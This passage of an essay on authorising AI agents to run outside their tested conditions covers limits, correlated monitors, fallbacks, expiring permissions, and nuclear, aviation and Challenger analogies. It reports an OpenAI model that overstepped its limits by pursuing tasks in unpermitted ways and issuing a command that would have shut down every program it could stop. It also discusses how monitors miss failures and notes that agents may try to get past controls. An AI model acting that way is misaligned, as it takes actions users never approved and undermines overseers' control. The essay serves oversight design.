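A limit therefore holds against whatever the system tries to do only if it is strong enough to withstand the attempt. An owner can still test this more easily than she can test the agent's behavior in every new condition, because she can have someone attack the restriction directly without waiting for the agent to reach the twelfth hour of a live migration. The attacker should be at least as skilled and persistent as the agent, which is becoming difficult to arrange. Removing something altogether is also safer than guarding it, since an agent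 cannot misuse a password that does not exist anywhere on its network.

OpenAI used limits and detectors together on 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It tightened controls without waiting for its evaluations to establish whether Astra had reached that level, which is the right response when evidence about a dangerous capability is missing. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have lost some time and computing power.

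### Whether strict limits leave anything useful

Limits on an AI system can remove the reason for using it. An agent that can't change anything is very safe, but it can't migrate a database. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what must be given up to make a system safe, and note that people are more likely to avoid the tax when it is high. Building only AI systems as capable as those of 2010 would prevent catastrophes, but few developers would agree to it. On a smaller scale, if a limit stops the agent every ten minutes, an engineer with a deadline will probably remove it within a week.

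The objection holds for blanket restrictions, but the dangerous part of a job is often a small part of the work. Suppose the agent's 12 hours of work consist of 11 hours of copying and 15 four-minute switches, and only the switches affect customers immediately. If the agent may only copy, it still does 11 of the 12 hours. A program compares each copy with the original, and an engineer runs the switch if they match. She has to be awake for the switches, but she can save them for the next evening.

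This arrangement does not remove the need for a detector, because a bad copy that passes the comparison will still cost $50,000 after the switch. If m is the share of bad copies that the comparison misses, the expected loss per table is

R = p × [(1 − m) × $100 + m × $50,000]

If the agent ruins 1% of its copies, the comparison can miss no more than about 1.8% of the ruined copies without exceeding the $10 limit. The comparison is a small program that does one thing, and the owner can test it before the migration by planting errors in copies. If it finds all of 165 independent errors like those the agent would make, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.8%. With the limit in place, much of the evidence can come from testing the program instead of the agent, which is harder to test. The limit also gives the engineer time to use the program.

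Some AI systems make decisions that can't be delayed. One that dispatches ambulances, for example, has to send them while they are needed. The owner can still reduce the scale, perhaps by using the system in one district with a human dispatcher beside it, but each decision carries the full risk. If every acceptable limit makes the system worthless, its value depends on doing something nobody has tested. The owner then has to test it, leave the job to people or accept the risk openly. A monitor may interfere less with the work than a limit does, but that is not evidence that it will catch the mistakes.

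### Checks that miss the same mistakes

Where detectors are unavoidable, owners often combine several and multiply their miss rates. Assume that 1% of the agent's tasks go wrong, that a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones, and that a human reviewer catches 80%. If the monitor and the reviewer fail independently, the share of tasks that go wrong and get past both is

1% × 10% × 20% = 0.02%

or two in 10,000. But the reviewer may lean on the monitor, reading carefully when it raises an alert and skimming when it does not. Suppose she catches only 20% of the mistakes that the monitor misses. The share is then

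1% × 10% × 80% = 0.08%

or eight in 10,000, four times as many.

The owner could not see the difference in the reviewer's overall record. If the reviewer catches 87% of the mistakes that the monitor also catches and 20% of the rest, she still catches about 80% in total. The owner has to measure how many of the monitor's misses the reviewer catches. The owner would have to plant about 500 mistakes to get 50 that the monitor misses, since it catches nine out of ten. It takes less work to prevent the problem by having the reviewer judge some tasks before she sees the monitor's verdict.

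The 1% is an assumption that no test in the new conditions supports. The other two rates are hardly better supported if they come from the old conditions. This table gives the results for 10,000 tasks under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Tasks that go wrong | Missed by the monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| The reviewer leans on the monitor | 100 | 10 | 8 |
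| The same, and the monitor now catches only half | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| The same, and 5% of tasks go wrong | 500 | 250 | 200 |

The last result in the table is 100 times the first, although none of the assumptions is far-fetched. Dependence between the checks has a limited effect, because a reviewer who caught nothing would still leave only ten bad tasks in the second row. The assumed failure rate has no limit below 100%. An owner who reports that 0.02% of tasks go wrong and get past both checks should therefore also report the assumed 1% failure rate and label it a guess.

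Yang's measurements suggest that the dependence in the example is realistic, at least for AI monitors. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the about 1.1% expected if they had failed independently. Combining one of the judges with the pattern-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and the judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

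Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2. Measured values of n were between about 1.2 and 1.6 for pairs of AI judges, and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules combined with one judge. In the example, the monitor and the dependent reviewer both miss the same 8% of bad tasks, so n is about 1.3, which is typical of two AI judges.

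Yang acknowledges that the study's confidence intervals are too wide to establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The study also did not include an attacker, who could look for actions that pass both. Even so, the results are a good reason to choose checks that work in different ways. An owner can easily waste money by choosing the most accurate check instead. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed 20% fewer dangerous actions by itself, but it caught none of the actions that a panel of three judges missed.

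Programs written by AI models show the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

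A long list of safeguards can be very misleading. Dung and Mai give an example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

Pairing a human reviewer with an AI system may work better than pairing two AI systems. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even an imperfect AI system can be a useful second check, because human reviewers are known to lose attention, overlook things in plain sight, and gradually come to accept departures from procedure as normal. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the person and the AI system making unrelated errors, and a reviewer who waits for the AI system to raise an alert loses that advantage.

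### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it responded after its evaluations missed failures in an internal model. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it sometimes pursued its task in ways its users had not permitted, and it kept trying where earlier models would have stopped. In some cases, each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

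OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It then replayed past cases with the new safeguards and restored limited access.

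This was a sensible order. OpenAI paused first, so it did not have to rely on a monitor it had not yet built. The new evaluations also address the lack of evidence directly, which no compensating control can do. When OpenAI restored access, it still restricted who could use the model, so it did not depend entirely on the new monitor.

The replay is the main evidence OpenAI gives that the new safeguards work, and it is thin. OpenAI does not say how many cases were in its small set or what share of the misbehavior the safeguards caught. If there were 20 independent cases and the safeguards caught 18, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would be 28%.

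A larger set would still have had other problems. The cases were failures OpenAI had already noticed, so the set could not include any it had missed. OpenAI does not report holding any cases out while it designed the safeguards, and a monitor usually does better on cases its designers had in mind. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat its misbehavior in a replay. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test the monitor, so only replays in which it misbehaves should count.

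OpenAI rated all of the missed cases as low in severity. In one of them, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The outcome was harmless partly by luck, so someone assessing the safeguards would probably rate the case by what the command could have done.

No outsider checked the replay or the severity ratings. The payment card industry would not accept a compensating control assessed this way. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, an assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot assess it. OpenAI did not have to follow that rule, and it deserves some credit for publishing its failures. But a company that designs a safeguard, selects the test cases and grades the results could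 be too generous at each step.

OpenAI also reports that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This evidence is useful because it comes from actual use, but many of the possible failures would have come to light only if the monitor detected them. The company has continued to adjust the safeguards, aiming to interrupt users less often without weakening protection, but every adjustment makes the original replay less relevant. Replaying the cases after each change would take little effort.

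The owner of the coding agent could improve on this with little effort by setting aside a third of her past incidents before anyone designs a monitor, asking an engineer from another team to grade the replays, and recording the number of cases as well as the number caught.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Many plans for AI systems name staff as the final compensating control, expecting them to take over if the system fails. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby counts a fallback as a control only if people are available to do the work, still know how to do it without the AI system, and practise often enough to maintain that ability, and calls a fallback that fails this test fictional. Shelby writes mainly about British financial firms, which must show regulators that important services can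 survive disruption.

A fallback can become inadequate without anyone deciding to give it up. One of Shelby's examples is a firm that uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre in case the assistant fails. Suppose the firm receives 3,000 enquiries a day and has 50 employees who can answer 60 each. The assistant takes over 2,400 of the enquiries, and the firm reduces its staff to 15, who can comfortably answer the remaining 600. If the assistant then fails, the staff can answer only 900 enquiries a day, leaving 2,100 unanswered, even though the call centre is still the fallback in the firm's plan.

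In another of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then retires the rules. The bank now has no fallback, and may not notice until it needs one. Shelby recommends that the bank consider maintaining the old rules, or else openly accept that it depends on the model. He also warns that AI systems often keep running as their performance gets worse, so a firm should decide beforehand how many wrong answers count as a failure. Otherwise, the firm may never switch to its fallback, even if the fallback is well staffed.

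The paper supports its framework with invented examples, so it provides no evidence of how common fictional fallbacks are. The argument needs little evidence, since a person who is not there cannot take over. It is harder to say how much practice is enough, and the answer surely differs between a call centre and a database team.

Yang's study incidentally shows how much an absent reviewer can matter. One of the AI judges recommended human review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, instead of allowing or blocking them. With the same decisions from the judge, 1.4% of the 560 are missed if a person is there to stop those actions, and 9.8% if nobody is.

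For the migration, the fallback might be for engineers to move the remaining tables with a conventional script. The owner should find out who would do this, when they last did it and how long one table takes, preferably by having them move one. She should also check that she has not counted anyone twice. If the on-call engineer is the second approver, the reviewer of finished tables and the only person who can run the script, all three controls depend on one person.

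## Who may authorise continued operation, and for how long

Even well-tested compensating controls leave some residual risk. Whoever accepts that risk decides that the system may run anyway, and answers for the result. NIST's *Manage*, the part of its Playbook on responding to risks, suggests that organisations document which residual risks they have accepted, which they have transferred to someone else and which they have barely reduced. Its entry on residual risk does not specify who should accept a risk or for how long.

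Suppose the migration went well and the company now wants the coding agent to reorganise 20 tables a day, without waiting weeks for tests on realistic data. A written permission to start might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What nobody has tested | The agent's work on live data |
| Controls | The agent writes only to copies, a program compares each copy with the original, and an engineer makes the switch |
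| Residual risk | An expected loss of up to $200 a day, if the agent ruins no more than 1% of its copies |
| Accepted by | The head of customer operations |
| Expires | After ten days |
| Ends early if | The model version changes, the comparison program misses a planted error, or a ruined table reaches customers |
| When it ends | The agent's credentials stop working, and engineers use the conventional script |
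| Previous renewals | None |

The statement of residual risk includes the assumption behind it, so whoever signs can see that the $200 figure depends on a guess about live data. The agent's credentials expire on the same day as the permission, because otherwise the agent would keep running until someone remembered to stop it.

### Why the person who needs the output should not decide alone

Under the runbook, the head of the database team decides what happens to a job that has stopped overnight. Letting the AI system run outside its tested conditions for ten days is a bigger decision, and she is badly placed to make it alone because her team has to meet the deadline.

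For the overnight job, stopping was worthwhile when the probability of ruining a table was above 4%. But if her department bears the whole cost of the delay and only a tenth of the cost of the lost orders, stopping is worthwhile for the department only above 40%. She could make this mistake honestly, because she hears about the delay every morning, while the lost orders appear in another department's figures.

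The best argument for letting her decide is that she knows the database and can answer in five minutes. The head of customer operations may not understand what the comparison program checks, and people asked to approve something they don't understand usually sign it. Waiting for the head of operations' signature also costs money, and could cost much more in an emergency.

This is a good reason for the database team to write the proposal and for an engineer from another team to explain its weak points to the approver, but not for the database team to accept a risk that falls mostly on customers. A second signature might take only an hour every ten days. Stopping or restricting the agent should need no second signature, though the AI laboratories' published frameworks do not name anyone with that power. For urgent decisions, nuclear plants and airlines have found ways to settle most of the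 question beforehand.

### Deadlines in nuclear plants

The licence of an American nuclear plant includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. For each way the plant can fail to meet these requirements, the specifications give a required action and a completion time.

The standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, for example, cover the loss of one emergency diesel generator. Operators have an hour to check the plant's connections to the outside grid, and must repeat the check every eight hours. Within 24 hours they must confirm that the other generator does not have the same fault. They have 72 hours to repair the broken one, although many plants have since obtained more time. If they miss the deadline, they must take the reactor to hot standby within six hours and to cold shutdown within 36.

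The specifications also require operators facing an unlisted condition to begin preparing to shut down within an hour and to reach hot standby within seven. The rule can be this simple because a plant's operators already have a well-rehearsed end state, whereas the owner of a coding agent has to build one.

A plant that wants a longer completion time can justify it by calculating the added risk. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, measures this as the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

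added risk = (risk per day with the equipment out − normal risk per day) × days

The NRC considers an increase of less than one in a million in the probability of core damage small for a single outage. Dividing a fixed allowance like this by the added risk per day gives the maximum duration. If a broken pump raises the probability of core damage by one in ten million per day, the plant uses up the allowance in ten days.

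For a one-time extension, NRC's guide permits ten times as much added risk if the plant takes effective compensatory measures, such as testing the backup equipment before the work begins. In the example, that would allow 100 days. The guide warns against relying too heavily on such measures, and the plant cannot count any it was already relying on. The plant must present its risk both with and without the measures. It must also restrict which other equipment may be out of service at the same time, since outages that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

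The guide also allows a plant to compare the risks of shutting down with the risk of continuing, but the danger of shutting down is not a sufficient reason to extend the deadline. If both risks are unacceptably large, the plant should look for ways to reduce them.

These figures come from the 2011 edition, which NRC replaced in 2021 with *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2*. Some plants can now use a real-time risk calculation to extend certain completion times, up to a maximum of 30 days. NRC reports approving 62 of 71 applications to do this. A plant that unexpectedly cannot meet a condition can also ask the regulator to temporarily hold off enforcement, under the process described in NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. In each case, the plant's managers need the agreement of an outside body that does not earn money from selling electricity.

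In July 2026, the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor licensing rules. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarises the 17 main provisions, none of which changes completion times.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

No list of conditions covers every emergency, and a rule can sometimes forbid the safest action. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations therefore lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications. It may do so only in an emergency, when the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect the public equally well is immediately apparent. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, from the online edition of the regulations, has almost the same wording for plants licensed under a newer set of rules.

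Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone acts. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank that may approve it. The plant must also report the departure to the regulator within an hour.

This answers the objection about speed and local knowledge, because the person who decides is at the plant and understands it. She also has some independence from her employer, since the NRC licenses her personally. But she can use this power only to protect the public, not to keep generating electricity.

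The coding agent's runbook could include a similar rule. Suppose the runbook forbids the on-call engineer to restart the agent, but the return script has failed halfway and only the agent can put back the orders it moved. If no permitted action would protect customers equally well, she could restart the agent with the approval of the senior engineer on duty. She would have to report the restart to the head of customer operations within an hour. The rule would not cover a restart meant only to finish the tables on time.

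### Flying with broken equipment

Airlines make many more of these decisions than nuclear plants do, because some part of an airliner is often out of order. A minimum equipment list sets out which items may be broken at take-off and under what conditions. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and the airline writes its own version, which can be stricter but not more lenient. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work.

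An entry may require mechanics to secure or disconnect the broken item, or pilots to follow a different procedure. It may also restrict the flight. For example, an airliner can typically leave with a broken weather radar if no thunderstorms are expected on the route. Like limiting the coding agent to copies, this restriction avoids the conditions in which the missing equipment matters.

Most items also have a repair deadline. Under the American system, the airline has three days for items in category B, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day the crew recorded the fault. Each category A item has its own deadline. European rules let an airline with an approved procedure extend most deadlines once, by no more than the original interval, and only if events beyond its control prevented the repair. The airline must tell its regulator about the extension.

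With the list, a captain and a mechanic can decide at the gate within minutes, because experts who were under no pressure to depart have already decided which faults are tolerable. The captain can still refuse to fly an aircraft that the list allows. The owner of the coding agent could write a similar list, with entries such as "comparison program unavailable: the agent may read but not write, for up to three days".

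### A risk allowance for the coding agent

The owner can set a deadline for her agent as nuclear plant operators do, but measure the risk in dollars of expected loss. At the assumed 1% failure rate, and with the comparison program working, the expected loss is about $10 per table, or $200 a day for 20 tables. All of this is added risk if we assume that the conventional script never ruins a table. If the head of customer operations accepts a total expected loss of $2,000, the permission can last ten days.

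The deadline has to change if the risk does, so the permission should end as soon as the comparison program fails, whatever date is written on it. Without the program, every ruined copy would reach customers, and the expected loss would rise to $500 per table. If the program failed after four days, when the agent had already used $800 of the allowance, the remaining $1,200 would cover only two more tables.

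The calculation depends on an accurate failure rate. If the agent ruins 10% of its copies on live data, the added risk is about $2,000 a day and the allowance lasts one day. An owner who cannot tell whether the rate is 1% or 10% should plan for one day, or find a control that reduces how much the difference affects the risk.

### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators, which they know from years of operating records, and from models of how those parts work together. They could not test a whole reactor often enough to support limits of one in a million, which would take about three million trials without a failure. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so its owner can test only the whole system, and supporting even a limit of one in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000 trials without a failure.

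Reactor and airliner designs also change slowly. Thousands of aircraft of one type may fly for decades, so a regulator learns how often each item fails and what happens when it does. A company may replace its AI model every few months, and each new version makes the old failure records less relevant. If the coding agent's owner spent two months establishing a failure rate, an update could arrive before she had used the result.

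A broken radar is also easier to define than an untested condition, because the mechanic knows exactly what is missing and the rest of the aircraft behaves as before. When an agent works on unfamiliar data, any part of its behavior might change. The agent may also try to get past the controls meant to compensate for the lack of testing, which broken equipment does not do.

The procedures are therefore more useful to owners of AI systems than the numbers are. Owners can copy the listed conditions, the deadlines, the separate approver and the fixed end state without knowing a failure rate. They should set deadlines shorter than the calculated ones, because their estimates of daily risk are much less reliable.

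### Permissions that expire with their evidence

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for AI systems called Risk-Based Evaluability Design. Under this framework, every permission to operate needs a named authoriser, a date, an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the authoriser must not be the evaluator or the business owner. The record must give an upper bound on the residual risk or state that it cannot be estimated, and must never leave the risk at zero.

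The framework's most useful idea is to tie permission to continue operating to the evidence behind it. Each test result lists the parts of the system it depends on, such as the model, the prompt or an access permission, and how critical each one is. A result can also have an expiry date, and permission to operate cannot extend past that date. If a result depends critically on the model, a major model update invalidates it, and the claim it supported reverts to "unresolved". The organisation must not treat an unresolved claim as safe. After a minor update, the organisation has to repeat the test by a stated deadline. After a patch, someone only has to confirm that the result still applies.

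This handles small model updates better than repeating every test or none, but somebody still has to decide which updates are minor. Srivastava also acknowledges that the rules do not cover cases where many small patches add up to a large change.

The decision also goes to a higher authority if reviewers receive more alerts than they can handle, because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". The company with 209 alerts a day and time to review 60 would have to escalate on its first day.

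The framework sets out six stages for responding to a failure: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. An organisation can claim a stage only once it meets that stage's conditions, so a proposed fix does not count as a verified one. For serious harms, someone other than the team that made the fix must verify it. The learn stage requires at least one change to the evaluation, such as adding a new test or withdrawing old evidence. Following the stages strictly in order would be dangerous, because a fast agent needs to be contained before anyone tries to reproduce the problem. A separate default rule partly solves this by stopping the system after a completed serious harm.

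Srivastava demonstrates the framework on an invented customer service agent that issues refunds. A control against excessive refunds blocks all 25 test attempts, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 13.7%. This is above the 10% limit chosen beforehand, so the claim that the control works stays unresolved. After the organisation improves the control, it blocks all 60 attempts, the bound falls to 6%, and the claim counts as supported. The agent is still limited to a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence from realistic use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

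Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework on a real system, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether reviewers would agree on the status of a claim and whether organisations could afford the record-keeping. The existing software checks show only that the code follows the rules. The framework's statistics are also inconsistent. It counts 29 clean trials as enough to support a 10% limit, but the two-sided intervals in the worked example would require 36. An organisation with 30 clean trials would have enough under one formula but not the other, so it should choose its formula before testing.

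### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment or credit scoring and the safety components of some regulated products. Under Article 26, deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

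Under the Act, a deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to believe that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when people use it as instructed. A manager therefore cannot accept such a risk on the company's behalf. The Act does not specify who inside the company should order the suspension, so the company needs to name someone.

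Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider and take on much heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. This happens if the deployer repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that bought a general-purpose agent for office work would become a provider by using it to rank job applicants. It also happens if a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

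Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider describes, which is close to the idea of an evaluated envelope. A hospital that uses an X-ray model on children when the instructions limit it to adults would probably breach Article 26. It is less clear whether the hospital would also become the provider, because it changed the model's use but not its software.

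None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The coding agent would probably not be high-risk, so its owner has to set her own limits.

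### When exceptions become the rule

An organisation can keep approving the same exception indefinitely, even with a named approver and a written record. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found damage. They analysed it, concluded that the remaining margin was sufficient and let the shuttle fly again. More flights came back with damaged rings, and the damage came to be expected, even though the design did not allow for it. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, because the rings had never flown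 below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C).

Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that engineers had documented and reviewed each decision to accept the damage. Many people had believed that the managers broke the rules to meet a schedule. The case is more worrying than the gradual drift Rasmussen described, in which nobody notices the change, because people at NASA noticed the damage and formally approved flying with it.

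The successful flights were weak evidence. Twenty-four missions without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12% at 95% confidence, and none had launched in such cold weather. A company whose agent has worked outside its tested conditions for ten periods without visible harm has even less evidence, since it may not have noticed every failure.

Organisations can make repeated renewals harder to overlook by counting them and showing the number on every request. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had waived a launch restriction, imposed because of problems with a booster joint, for six flights in a row. An official asked for a sixth waiver should see that five have already been granted, which is easy to miss if each request describes only the next flight.

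Risk accepted in one period should also count towards the allowance for the next. The coding agent's permission allows $2,000 of added risk over ten days. After five renewals, the company would have accepted $12,000 of added risk, even though each permission stayed within the allowance. NRC's limit for a single outage has the same weakness, because technical specifications do not usually restrict how often a plant can enter the same condition. NRC therefore also limits how much a permanent change may add to a plant's average risk.

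After one renewal, the owner should have to either test the new conditions or withdraw from them. The permitted period can itself provide the evidence, so this rule is less harsh than it may look when the agent is doing valuable work and the tests are slow. At 20 tables a day, the agent would finish 299 in 15 days. If careful checks found no ruined copies, the owner could support a claim that the failure rate on live data is no more than 1%, all within a single renewal. She has to set that threshold before starting and count every failure against it. NASA's engineers instead revised what they considered acceptable as they found more damage.

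If a company cannot test a system and withdrawing it would cost too much, it can ask for permanent permission, but it should have to meet a stricter standard. The NRC's tenfold larger allowance applies only to one-time changes, and a company that keeps renewing a temporary permission is using the more lenient limit for a permanent condition.
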